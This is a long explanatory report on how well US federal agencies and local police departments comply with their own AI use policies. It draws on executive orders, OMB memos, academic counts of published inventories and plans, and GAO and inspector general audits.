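# How often government agencies comply with their own AI use policies

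## What the rules require and what counts as complying

Government agencies in the United States use artificial intelligence for very different purposes. The Department of Veterans Affairs runs models that estimate a veteran's risk of suicide, the Department of the Interior uses AI to detect invasive bullfrogs, and many police departments own license plate readers, cameras that record passing plates in a searchable database. Presidents, Congress and some city councils have written AI use policies, which are rules for how their own agencies may use these tools. An agency bound by such a policy usually belongs to the government that wrote it, and often gathers the evidence about its own behavior.

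American rules fall into two groups, federal and local. The federal rules cover nearly every kind of AI across the executive branch and come from executive orders, a statute and memos from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. The local rules are surveillance ordinances, city or county laws that require officials to disclose surveillance technology, whether or not it uses AI, and usually to get elected representatives' approval for it.

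### The federal rules, 2020 to 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 in December 2020. The order lists nine principles for AI in civilian government, including that it be lawful, accurate, understandable and regularly monitored (Federal Register, 2020). It also created the AI use case inventory, a yearly public list of each agency's current and planned AI applications, excluding classified and sensitive ones. After each inventory, an agency had 120 days to write a plan to fix or retire any application that broke the principles. It was then to "strive" to carry out the plan within 180 days if resources allowed. The order did not apply to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, research, or AI inside common products such as word processors. It does not give anyone a right to enforce it in court.

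Two years later, the *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) made the inventory a statutory duty, so a later president cannot cancel it by executive order. Congress told OMB to require an inventory from every agency except the Defense Department, and to have agencies publish their inventories as far as law and policy allow. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the whole act. The duty runs for five years, so it lapses around the start of 2028 unless Congress renews it. The inventory section sets no penalty for an agency that publishes nothing. In a short history of the requirement, FedScoop describes the first couple of reporting years as rocky.

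OMB's memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management*, issued under the Biden administration in March 2024, set the first detailed safeguards with a firm deadline. It covered "rights-impacting" AI, which significantly affects matters such as civil rights or access to public services, and "safety-impacting" AI, which affects matters such as human life or critical infrastructure. For both, agencies had to complete an impact assessment, test the system under realistic conditions, have it independently evaluated, monitor it and train its operators. For rights-impacting systems, they also had to check whether performance differed across demographic groups, notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them, and let them opt out in favor of a human where practicable. Agencies had to stop using any system that did not comply by December 1, 2024, until it did. An agency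 could ask OMB for an extension of up to a year, or its Chief AI Officer, the official responsible for its AI, could grant a waiver.

The administration changed seven weeks after that deadline. President Trump revoked the Biden executive order behind the memo and, on the third day of the new term, ordered a review of the policies that had resulted from it. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that revoking the order did not by itself determine what would happen to the steps agencies had already taken under it. On April 3, 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

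Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compared the two memos and found more continuity than the politics would suggest. The new memo keeps Chief AI Officers, the inventory, the definition of AI and the rule that agencies must stop using non-compliant systems. It merges the two old categories into one, "high-impact" AI, and drops the individual notice, the opt-out and the words "equity" and "bias". It also removes some uses, including election infrastructure and many school applications, from the list that OMB presumes to be risky. Friedler helped write the Biden-era Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and contributed to M-24-10, so the comparison comes from an interested party, but anyone can check the deletions. Friedler and Selbst also caution that some of the cuts may have been made only for length, since the new memo is about a third shorter.

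M-25-21 also removes extensions, the only form of relief that needed OMB's consent, and exempts pilot programs from the safeguards. Agencies no longer have to publish totals for AI uses they leave off their inventories, including how many affected rights or safety and whether they met the safeguards. The memo gives systems that had to comply by December 2024 until April 2026.

### What M-25-21 demands, and when

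Some duties apply only to the 24 large departments and agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. The memo's deadlines are set in days from April 3, 2025. Most of the calendar dates below match those in the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, a 2026 inspection of the Department of Agriculture.

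| Duty | Deadline | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Name a Chief AI Officer | June 2, 2025 | All agencies |
| Convene an AI governance board | July 2, 2025 | The 24 large agencies |
| Publish a compliance plan, or a statement that the agency uses no covered AI | September 30, 2025, then every two years until 2036 | All agencies |
| Publish an AI strategy | September 30, 2025 | The 24 large agencies |
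| Update policies on IT, data, cybersecurity and privacy | December 29, 2025 | All agencies |
| Write a generative AI policy | December 29, 2025 | All agencies |
| Publish an AI use case inventory | Yearly | All except Defense and intelligence |
| Apply the safeguards to high-impact AI, or stop using it | April 3, 2026 | All except intelligence |

Even this short list leaves room for dispute. The memo uses "should" for writing a generative AI policy and "must" for most other duties. The Agriculture inspectors still marked the department non-compliant for lacking such a policy, though a more lenient reader could have scored it differently.

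AI is high-impact when its output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on civil rights or privacy; access to education, housing, credit, employment and similar programs; access to critical government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure; or strategic assets. This applies even when a human is in the loop. OMB also lists fifteen kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including patient diagnosis and detecting benefits fraud. The list includes tracking private vehicles over time in public spaces for law enforcement, so a federal agency's license plate readers are presumed high-impact if they contain AI.

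An official can rebut the presumption by telling the Chief AI Officer in writing that a particular use does not meet the definition. OMB sees the document only if it asks for it, though the agency is supposed to publish a summary.

Once a system counts as high-impact, the agency must follow seven minimum risk management practices. It must test the system before deployment and complete an impact assessment, which is reviewed by a colleague who was not involved and signed by the official who accepts the risk. It must also monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer human review and appeal to people the system affects, and take feedback from users and the public. Some of these requirements are qualified: appeals apply "when appropriate", periodic human review "where feasible", and a fail-safe "when practicable". An agency without an appeal process may therefore have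 broken the rule or may have judged that no appeal was appropriate, and outsiders cannot tell which.

Agencies can also lawfully leave out some safeguards. The Chief AI Officer may waive any safeguard for a given system after finding in writing that compliance would raise overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, but does not need anyone's approval. A pilot is exempt if it is small and short, the officer certifies it, and the agency applies the safeguards where practicable and lets people choose whether to take part where possible. An agency that properly uses either route complies with the memo as fully as one that applies every safeguard. The weak point is that the same officer is responsible for both promoting AI adoption and enforcing the safeguards.

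The memo does not cover AI that is part of a national security system. Intelligence agencies don't have to provide an inventory or apply the safeguards. The Defense Department publishes no inventory, but it must still apply the safeguards to its high-impact AI outside national security systems. It must also report its waivers under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), though outsiders have no public list of systems to compare those waivers with. The amount of AI left out of public inventories may well be growing. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a June 2026 presidential directive urges those agencies to adopt AI faster and work more closely with AI companies.

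### How a surveillance ordinance works

Under the local rules, a police department that wants to buy license plate readers, drones or face recognition must write an impact report describing the technology, what it costs, what data it collects and whom it might harm. The department must also draft a use policy that states the permitted purposes, who may search the data, how long the department keeps it and which outside agencies may see it. In some cities, a privacy commission reviews both documents. The city council or county board then holds a public vote and can approve, amend or refuse the proposal. After approval, the department reports periodically, often every year, on how it used the technology, and the council or board can revisit its decision.

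Equipment that a department already owned when the law passed needs separate rules. San Francisco told departments to list such equipment within 60 days and let them keep using it until the Board of Supervisors adopted a policy for it. This is sensible, since switching everything off overnight could hurt real investigations, but it also means that a department can comply while using an old system with no approved policy, however long approval takes. The city also allows emergency use without approval, but the department must stop within seven days or when the emergency ends, whichever comes sooner, and must report to the Board within 60 days of the emergency's start.

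The ordinances cover far less technology than the federal memos but regulate it more tightly. A council votes on each technology by name, and the use policy sets rules for individual searches. M-25-21 leaves nearly all such detail to the agency.

### Who checks, and who can impose a consequence

| Body | What it examines | What it can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| OMB | Inventories, compliance plans, waiver reports | Ask questions, demand documents, issue new instructions |
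| Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress | Whether agencies across government meet their duties | Recommend, and report to Congress |
| Inspectors general, independent offices inside agencies | One agency's systems and records, in depth | Recommend, and refer suspected crimes to prosecutors |
| City auditors | Local departments' records and practices | Recommend |
| City councils and county boards | Impact reports, use policies, periodic reports | Refuse or withdraw approval, cut funds |
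| Courts | The case that a plaintiff brings | Order a government to act or stop |

No body in the top half of the table has to approve a federal agency's high-impact system before it runs. OMB comes closest, and agencies fear its budget arm, but M-25-21 does not tie money to AI compliance. Friedler and Selbst argue that OMB's one technical office could not feasibly oversee thousands of uses, so OMB's requirements have to be easy to check and concern risk procedures more than results. The severe sanction in M-25-21 is ending the use of a system, which each agency applies to itself.

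Auditors can examine an agency more closely but cannot force it to act. In late 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on federal AI requirements. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that by July 2025 three agencies had carried out four of them. OMB declined to meet with GAO for the 2025 review. Agencies tend to be more receptive to inspectors general. The Agriculture Department agreed to all four recommendations from its inspector general and set completion dates between June and December 2026, though the inspector general could not have forced it to.

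Executive Order 13960 disclaims any enforceable right, and the OMB memos are instructions within the executive branch, so a person harmed by a federal AI system generally has to sue under some other law. Local ordinances can give people more power to sue. San Francisco lets an affected person seek a court order against the city if it fails to correct a violation within 30 days of written notice, and a plaintiff who wins recovers attorney's fees.

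### Filing, accuracy and conduct

Saying that an agency complies can mean that the required document exists, that the document is true and complete, or that staff do what it says. An agency can comply in one of these senses without complying in all three.

Suppose a city's police department runs license plate readers under a surveillance ordinance. The department wrote the impact report, and the council approved a use policy. The policy requires the department to delete records after 30 days, bars it from sharing them outside the state, and lets officers search only for an open case, whose number they must enter. The department posts its annual report on the city website on time. Anyone can check these filings online in ten minutes, and the program meets every filing requirement.

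An auditor then gets access to the vendor's settings page. Records stay in the database for 365 days because nobody changed the vendor's default. The sharing list includes 60 agencies in other states. The annual report lists 40 cameras, but the invoices show 52. The program fails on accuracy because its documents don't match how it actually operates. The errors could be unintentional, since the officer who wrote the report may have copied the previous year's.

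The search log is worse. Officers ran 1,000 searches in one month, and 50 have no case number. Another 30 have a proper case number, but it comes from an unrelated burglary, and all 30 searches are for the license plate of a sergeant's former partner. Checking only whether the field is filled would miss them. To catch the sergeant, somebody has to compare the log with the case files, or the former partner has to complain.

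Federal duties fall into the same three categories. Publishing an inventory is filing, and whether it lists every system is accuracy. Conduct is whether staff test a system, monitor it and switch it off when it fails. The Agriculture Department's Office of Inspector General credited the department with publishing its yearly inventory but could not verify that the list was complete or accurate, because the department relied entirely on what system owners chose to report.

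The safeguard declarations have a similar weakness. OMB has agencies fill in nine risk management fields for every fully deployed high-impact use. Seven are multiple choice, including one on whether pre-deployment testing took place. Agencies do not have to attach the test results, so a "yes" is rather weak evidence of anything beyond the filing itself.

### A rate needs its denominator

A compliance rate depends on which agencies, systems or searches are counted in the denominator. In the invented city, 950 of 1,000 searches carried a case number, so the chief can report 95 percent compliance with that rule. Suppose officers ran 60 of the 1,000 searches as favors for outside agencies, and 45 of the 50 searches without a case number were among them. Compliance for that group is 25 percent. Both figures are correct, but a resident worried about data sharing would want the second.

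The count of federal AI uses against which compliance is measured leaves out many uses, and agencies or OMB control most of the exclusions. It omits defense, intelligence and national security systems, along with most basic and applied research. Twenty common uses of commercial software, such as drafting documents or generating code, need only a collective entry unless they are high-impact. Agencies may also withhold a use from the public list where the law allows, but OMB forbids doing so merely to avoid embarrassment or hide a violation. As FedScoop has pointed out, the inventories were not designed to capture every federal use of AI. The 2025 inventories listed 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 2,133 at 41 agencies the year before, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. OMB changed the reporting categories between the two years,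 so part of the increase may reflect that change rather than greater use of AI.

Government Executive (2026) reported that agencies declared 445 of those uses to be high-impact, 215 of them at Veterans Affairs. That department's uses therefore count for nearly half of any governmentwide compliance rate for the April 2026 deadline. If Veterans Affairs had met every safeguard and no other agency had met any, the rate would still be 48 percent. At least one agency, Agriculture, missed the deadline.

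The figure of 445 depends on agencies' judgment, which can change. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported in August that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, considers some hiring uses likely to fall outside the high-impact category, including tools that support the evaluation of applicants. M-25-21 presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact, but only when the AI serves as a principal basis for a decision, which leaves room for OPM's reading. If an agency had ten high-impact systems, six of which met the safeguards, and it reclassified the other four, all hiring tools, its compliance rate would rise from 60 to 100 percent, though job applicants would face the same software.

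## Academic counts of published plans and inventories

Someone without access to agency files can list every agency that had to publish a document and then look for it. Researchers at Stanford University did this in late 2022 and again in October 2024. Their counts are the closest thing to a governmentwide compliance rate for AI rules, but they mostly measure whether agencies published the required documents, and the rates vary widely depending on which agencies are included in the denominator.

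### The 2022 search

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, studied three measures from the first Trump administration. Executive Order 13859 of February 2019 aimed to promote American AI research and industry, Executive Order 13960 created the AI use case inventory, and the AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to write guidance on government AI and the Office of Personnel Management to create a job category for AI work. The researchers identified 45 requirements in the three texts by looking for instructions that a federal body "shall" do something. In October and November 2022, they searched public sources for evidence that each one had been carried out.

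The scoring favored the agencies. The researchers counted a cloud computing report as done even though it came out about 16 months late. Where a text called for continuing effort rather than a document, they accepted strong public signs of effort. When outsiders could not tell whether an agency had complied, the researchers usually recorded "not known" rather than a failure.

For two of the duties, they also checked each agency individually. To imitate a member of the public, they tried the web address the government had prescribed for the document, ran a Google search, and searched both the agency's own website and AI.gov, the government's AI portal. A document they could not find by any of these four methods might still exist, but it was hardly accessible to the public.

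### How many of the 45 requirements

The published percentages contradict one another. The abstract puts the share of verified requirements at fewer than 40 percent. The text gives "11 of 45 requirements, or roughly 27 percent", although 11 of 45 is 24 percent. The summary table has 27 percent under "not implemented" and 16 percent under "implemented". The appendix settles the matter, because it assigns the requirements of each law to a category one by one:

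| Law | Carried out | Not known | Not carried out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13859 | 9 | 13 | 1 | 23 |
| Executive Order 13960 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 16 |
| AI in Government Act | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| All three | 12 | 26 | 7 | 45 |

The correct figure is 12 of 45, or 27 percent. The summary table's two outer column headings are swapped, and the count of 11 in the text is one too low. The phrase "fewer than 40 percent" comes from the first version of the study, *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It is true but imprecise, because 39 percent is the rate for Executive Order 13859 alone, the highest of the three.

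The 27 percent rate is a minimum. If agencies had carried out all 26 of the requirements whose status is unknown, it would be 84 percent. Most of the 45 requirements also have little to do with how agencies use AI, since they concern matters such as research budgets, technical standards and fellowships. For Executive Order 13960, which does govern agencies' own use, the researchers could verify that 2 of 16 requirements had been carried out. They counted the entire inventory duty as one requirement and marked it as not carried out, even though some agencies had filed inventories.

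The researchers could verify that 7 of the 26 requirements with deadlines (27 percent) had been carried out, nearly the same share as for those without deadlines (5 of 19, or 26 percent). Deadlines did make failure easier to see. All seven requirements listed as "not carried out" had deadlines, while 14 of the 19 without one were listed as "not known".

### Five AI plans from 41 agencies

Executive Order 13859 required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for regulating AI. The plans were due in May 2021. By November 2022, Lawrence and colleagues could find five, from the Departments of Energy, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency, and the US Agency for International Development. The five include both Energy's plan, which had "None" in every section, and the Health and Human Services plan, which listed 11 relevant statutes, 32 collections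 of AI-related information and four planned regulatory actions.

Five of 41 agencies, or 12 percent, had published plans, but the 41 is an estimate. The order left it to a White House committee to decide which agencies it covered. The researchers found no published list, and a committee member they asked did not reply, so they counted the Cabinet-level departments and agencies, 19 independent regulators and the US Agency for International Development. Some of the 36 agencies that appear not to have complied, such as the Federal Maritime Commission, may not have been required to produce a plan. The plans also concern private-sector AI, so the 12 percent does not directly measure how well agencies follow rules on their own AI use.

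### One inventory rule, six rates

The inventories do bear on agencies' own use. They were due in March 2022 under instructions from the Chief Information Officers Council, a body of federal technology chiefs. Neither the order nor the instructions made clear whether a bureau had to report separately from its department, or whether an agency with no AI had to say so. Lawrence and colleagues therefore calculated the share of agencies without an inventory in six ways:

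| Agencies in the denominator | Without an inventory | Share | What the choice assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 220 agencies and sub-agencies | 168 | 76% | Every bureau has AI to report |
| 78 parent agencies | 61 | 78% | A department's list covers all its bureaus, and a tiny board weighs as much as a department |
| 125 agencies and sub-agencies with more than 400 staff | 78 | 62% | Large bodies use AI, and small ones can be left aside |
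| 37 large parent agencies | 21 | 57% | Large bodies use AI, and a department's list covers its bureaus |
| 49 large agencies and sub-agencies with known AI | 23 | 47% | AI uses that researchers found in 2019 still exist and fall under the order |
| 23 large parent agencies with known AI | 11 | 48% | The same, and one bureau's AI obliges the whole department to file |

The Justice Department's compliance rate depends on whether the department is counted as a whole or by bureau. It published an inventory with entries from two of its 14 sub-agencies in the study, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration. Counted as a parent agency, Justice is one success out of one. Counted by bureau, it is three successes out of 15, because the other 12 sub-agencies do not appear. Some of those 12 may have had no AI, and others may have ignored the department's request, but readers cannot tell which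 from the inventory.

The last two rows use outside evidence to address that problem. A 2020 study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, searched for machine learning at 142 large agencies. Based on its findings, 49 agencies subject to the inventory rule had known uses of AI. If one of those agencies published nothing, it probably broke the rule. The Department of Housing and Urban Development published a statement that it had no AI. This counts as compliance in the broad rows but as failure in the narrow ones, because the 2020 study had found AI in use there.

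Narrowing the count from 220 agencies to 49 excludes 171, about 145 of which had no inventory. The true failure rate was 47 percent if none of those 171 agencies used AI and 76 percent if all of them did. The lower figure seems too low, since the 2020 study looked only for machine learning and stopped searching in August 2019, and AI use probably grew over the next three years.

The researchers call 47 percent a minimum, but their appendix has a lower figure. Of the 22 large departments and agencies covered by both the Chief Financial Officers Act and the inventory rule, 17 had published an inventory or a statement that they had no AI, which leaves 23 percent without either. Seventeen is also the total for all 78 parent agencies, so apparently none of the other 56 had filed anything. The compliance rate is therefore 77 percent among the large agencies and 22 percent among all parent agencies.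 The first rate is the better measure of whether the big departments obeyed, and the second is the better measure of how far the order reached.

These rates count an incomplete inventory as full compliance. Homeland Security counts as having filed, but its inventory omitted the face recognition service that Customs and Border Protection uses to match travelers, even though that service has its own public website. The Social Security Administration listed five uses but omitted its anti-fraud system. The Energy Department reported 45 uses from three offices, although its fossil energy office alone had advertised more than 60 AI projects in 2020. GAO, which had access to the agencies, later audited the completeness of inventories across government.

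### Weak capacity and vague mandates

Lawrence and colleagues blame the poor results on agencies' lack of technical staff, committed leaders and people to do the work. They argue that vague orders made the problem worse by leaving each agency to work out whether it was covered and what counted as AI.

Vagueness is the better documented of the two explanations. There was no list of agencies required to publish AI plans, and no guidance on how an agency's failure to respond would be interpreted. The definition of AI was broad enough that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration disclosed 36 of the Commerce Department's 49 uses, and most of those 36 were scientific. Customs and Border Protection, however, left out face recognition.

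The evidence that agencies lacked capacity is more indirect. Lawrence and colleagues cite earlier scholarship on understaffed agencies and an estimate that fewer than 2 percent of new machine learning PhDs went into government in 2020. Large departments complied better, which fits their account, but the same pattern could arise if small agencies had no AI to declare or if the White House ignored them. The researchers do not rule out other explanations. Agencies may have expected that an order signed by a departing president in December 2020 would not last, or may have put off a duty that carried no penalty.

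After the first version of the study came out in December 2022, at least eight agencies, including the Treasury, the Education Department and the General Services Administration, published an inventory or an explanation. The researchers do not claim that their study caused this. If the publicity did prompt these agencies to publish, some of them could have complied earlier.

### Chief AI Officers and compliance plans in 2024

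OMB's memo M-24-10 set clearer rules, which allowed a second test of compliance. It required every covered agency to name a Chief AI Officer by late May 2024. By September 24, each agency also had to publish either a compliance plan or a written statement that it did not use covered AI, so agencies with nothing to report could no longer comply by staying silent. In *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) searched for the officers and the documents at 266 agencies, with a cutoff of October 20, 2024. They also interviewed some Chief AI Officers anonymously and read the agencies' budget requests.

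Researchers found a publicly named chief AI officer at 80 of the 266 agencies, or 30 percent, and at 94 percent of the 35 largest. The 30 percent is not a compliance rate, because agencies had to publish their plans but could name an officer to OMB without putting the name on their websites. The researchers think the true number of appointments was much higher. Of the 80 officers, 71 already held another senior post, such as chief information officer. Only the Justice Department had brought in someone from outside government.

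Fifty-five agencies had published either a compliance plan (42) or a statement that they had no covered AI (13). They included all 24 Chief Financial Officers Act agencies, five of which were some weeks late, and six of the 11 other large independent agencies, three of which were late. Together, 30 of these 35 agencies (86 percent) had published one of the two documents. The rate for the whole government was 55 of 86, or 64 percent, if a department's plan also covers its bureaus. The count also depends on the date of the search. FedScoop found 22 plans in an initial search around the September deadline, and noted that the rules for plans, unlike those for inventories, did not specify a web address.

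Wang and colleagues compare their 86 percent with the 12 percent of agencies that had published AI plans in 2022, and conclude that implementation had improved significantly. It surely had, but the comparison overstates the change because only the 2022 count includes small regulators. That count covered 41 agencies, 19 of them Chief Financial Officers Act agencies, and all five published plans came from those 19. Among large agencies, the rate therefore rose from 26 percent to 100 percent. That is still a very big improvement, even though the 2024 search took place less than a month after the deadline and the 2022 search took place 18 months after.

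What was in the plans is less impressive. OMB had given agencies a template, which the researchers reconstructed from phrases that recurred in several plans and turned into 18 scoring criteria. Of the 42 plans:

- 37 mentioned an internal body to govern AI.
- 31 described how the agency would collect AI uses from its bureaus.
- 23 explained how the inventory would be comprehensive.
- 15 had a procedure for uses that might qualify for exclusion from the inventory.
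- 14 reported safeguards for generative AI, and 9 explained how those safeguards worked.

The plans are also promises, and an agency that described a good process in September 2024 may not have followed it. In *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, reviewed 31 of the plans and found most of them vague and detached from real uses of AI. Its one favorable finding was that many agencies had adopted the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

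Clearer instructions seem to have improved filing a lot, but other things had also changed since 2022, including the level of White House interest, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from clarity alone. Agencies' capacity had hardly caught up. Only 20 agencies asked for staff to support their Chief AI Officer in the 2025 budget, and outside the Defense Department they requested between one and nine positions. The Commerce Department called AI governance "broadly unfunded", and the Treasury complained that definitions kept changing. After their interviews, Wang and colleagues worried about "compliance theater", in which officials meet the short deadlines but have little time left for the leadership the deadlines were meant to produce.

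### Compliance that nobody published

Searches of public sources miss work that agencies do but never announce. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* covers 150 requirements in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The White House said that agencies had completed 21 of them within 90 days and 69 by 180 days, while the researchers could confirm 11 and 49, respectively. The gap could mean that the White House exaggerated or that agencies did the work without publishing proof. GAO, which can ask agencies for their records, examined 13 requirements from the same order that were due by March 2024 and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them, as Wang and colleagues note. GAO examined a different sample, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a lack of public confirmation is weak evidence that an agency failed to comply.

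### Counts since M-25-21

No academic team appears to have repeated the agency-by-agency search for the compliance plans that M-25-21 required by September 2025. Journalists have read the available plans, and FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* reports that agencies cited many of the same barriers as before and varied widely in their approach to high-impact uses. Fifty-six agencies have 2025 inventories, but there is no settled total to compare that number with. The number also depends on the date of the count, since FedScoop found that the General Services Administration posted its inventory after other agencies.

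In the main academic work since the new memo, *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) linked inventory entries from 2023, when there were 710, with those from 2024 and 2025. The government does not give each AI use a lasting identifier, so the researchers matched names and descriptions by computer and checked the doubtful pairs by hand. They found 1,332 uses that appeared in both 2024 and 2025. They compared answers only where the rules required one in both years, so agencies were not penalized for questions that OMB had dropped.

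Of 272 matched uses that agencies had classed as rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024, 44 were no longer classed as high-impact in 2025, so they are excluded from any compliance rate for the safeguards. Some of these changes may be correct, since the definition had changed, but agencies gave little explanation. They moved 28 uses directly to "not high-impact", which requires no justification, and gave none for 18 of them. The Justice Department used the same sentence, which repeated the definition, for all 32 of its entries in the category for uses that an agency presumes are high-impact and then decides are not. Two offices also classified the same tool differently in 2025. The Office of Justice Programs classed PATTERN, which scores the risk that prisoners will reoffend, as high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons did not.

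Whether a required answer was missing depended mostly on the agency. One question asked whether a use had an authorization to operate (ATO), a senior official's formal decision that an information system is secure enough to run. Among matched uses, Justice supplied 105 of the 110 answers that were new in 2025, and Veterans Affairs accounted for 84 of the 89 new blanks. The Interior Department's answers went from mostly "yes" to mostly "no", with 52 uses switching from "yes" to "no". Those 52 systems probably did not all lose their security approval in a year. Interior may have read the question differently, since an approval can belong to a larger system that contains the AI, but the inventory does not show whether it did.

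Other researchers sometimes rely too heavily on the inventories. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), which uses them to illustrate a classification of AI uses, describes the federal inventory as "close to a census" because agencies must report whatever AI they use. But agencies do not always report as required, as the 2022 figures show, and the rules exclude many uses. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) distinguishes more carefully between the adoption that governments state and the use that their documents reveal. On this view, inventories offer more reliable detail, but they are better at showing which uses an agency acknowledges than which offices rely on language models every day.

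The inventories give even less evidence of how staff behave. The 2025 inventory asked whether agencies had set up adequate training for the people who operate their high-impact systems. Das and colleagues found that agencies reported doing so for 18 percent of deployed high-impact uses. Justice listed training as in progress for every entry. Veterans Affairs left the question blank for every entry, though it completed its answers for most uses after the April 2026 deadline. Where agencies reported adequate training, they did not explain what operators learned about overriding a wrong output.

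## Audits of whether federal AI inventories are complete

Auditors can demand internal records and question the staff who run AI systems, while outsiders can check an inventory only against AI uses they already know about. GAO and the Homeland Security inspector general have used this access at several agencies, and they found uses missing from the inventories wherever they looked for them.

### How an auditor tests an inventory

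The easiest check covers the entries already in the inventory. The auditor compares them with the government's template and looks for blank required fields, duplicates, contradictory dates and answers that the template does not allow. A computer can do most of this quickly. This check can find careless filing but not systems that nobody entered.

Many agencies keep an internal AI inventory that is longer than the public one. An auditor can compare the two to see what the agency withholds and ask why, but the comparison will not reveal systems missing from both.

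To find a use that appears on neither list, an auditor needs evidence from other sources, such as contracts, earlier audits, public websites or interviews with the heads of particular offices. GAO used all three approaches in its audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) between April 2024 and March 2026. The auditors tested entries for missing fields and illogical dates and compared the internal lists with the ones the Treasury had published. They then looked for missing tools by reading documents from their other IRS reviews and interviewing officials in criminal investigation, IT and procurement. Only this last step tests whether the list itself is complete, and it takes the most work.

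### Blank fields and misfiled entries

GAO's first governmentwide review, published in December 2023, mostly compared agencies' AI inventories with the instructions of the Chief Information Officers Council. The council had asked for each use's name, a contact, a summary, its stage of development and whether the public could see it. The review covered the 23 civilian agencies subject to the Chief Financial Officers Act and left out the Defense Department, which GAO had audited separately. Twenty of the 23 agencies reported 1,241 current and planned uses for fiscal year 2022.

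Five agencies had filled in everything for every use: the Education and Justice Departments, the National Science Foundation, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) and the Social Security Administration. Together they had 19 uses, 1.5 percent of the total. An inventory with one entry, like Education's, is much easier to complete than one with 390, like NASA's.

"Complete" here also describes only the entries an agency listed. The Stanford researchers had already found AI missing from Social Security's inventory and most sub-agencies missing from Justice's, but both inventories passed GAO's test, which was not designed to detect such gaps.

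The other 15 agencies' inventories had gaps or errors. Thirteen agencies left out required information, including the stage of development for 346 uses. Nine gave stages that were not permitted answers. Veterans Affairs, for example, entered "FDA approved" because, its officials said, none of the choices fit and the form had no "other" option. Four agencies listed some uses twice. Officials also blamed staff errors and different readings of the instructions.

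Some errors made the inventories too long. Nine agencies included 277 research uses that the rules told them to leave out, or 22 percent of the 1,241 uses reported. The State Department said it expected its research projects to go into use eventually. It also later removed 15 entries because they were not AI. Because the inventories also omitted some uses, subtracting the known errors from the total would not produce a reliable figure.

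The count of hidden uses is also rough. GAO counted 888 uses as public and 353 as sensitive or undisclosed, but it treated a use as undisclosed whenever the agency had not said it could be released. It counted none of the Energy Department's 117 uses as public, although the Stanford researchers had found 45 in public sources. Some of the 353 were probably not secret, and the agency had just not said whether they could be released.

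### What became of the 35 recommendations

GAO recommended that 15 agencies correct their inventories. In April 2026, GAO's page for the report still listed all 15 recommendations as open. Four of the report's 35 recommendations had been closed, the same number as in July 2025.

None of the four closed items concerned an inventory. Two required OPM to list the government's staff rotation programs and recommend how those programs could build AI expertise. The third required the Transportation Department to send OMB its plan on regulating AI. The fourth required OMB to publish a roadmap for its AI guidance. GAO accepted President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as a substitute because it listed OMB's tasks and deadlines. The order predates GAO's report and is no longer in force.

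Ten of the open recommendations concern a more serious duty, which is to plan how to fix or retire AI that violates the principles of Executive Order 13960. GAO found that ten agencies, including Homeland Security, Health and Human Services and the Treasury, had no such plan or had not finished or approved one. An agency can have a complete inventory without a plan for fixing or retiring noncompliant AI.

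Agencies may have acted on recommendations that GAO still lists as open. Most of GAO's notes on individual agencies date from 2024, and agencies have since published two more rounds of inventories under new templates. However, GAO found gaps in the 2023 inventories that Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs submitted. The Environmental Protection Agency said it had updated its inventory but did not give GAO a copy. GAO later told a congressional subcommittee that Veterans Affairs still had not carried out GAO's inventory recommendation.

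### Sixty-six missing uses at Homeland Security

In February 2024, GAO reported that one of the two cybersecurity uses in the Department of Homeland Security's public AI inventory was not AI, and that the department did not verify that the uses it listed were AI. The department's inspector general then took a broader look at how it governed AI and released the results on January 30, 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *Audit Flags DHS for Insufficient Governance of AI Use*.

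The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the department had at first left 66 AI uses out of its mandatory reporting, including the face recognition system at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The article does not give the year of the inventory, so it is hard to calculate what share of uses was omitted. The number is large compared with the department's early lists, however, since it reported only 21 uses for fiscal 2022.

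DHS documented 13 AI uses at least a year after it should have reported them, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*. It is unclear from the press accounts whether those 13 are among the 66.

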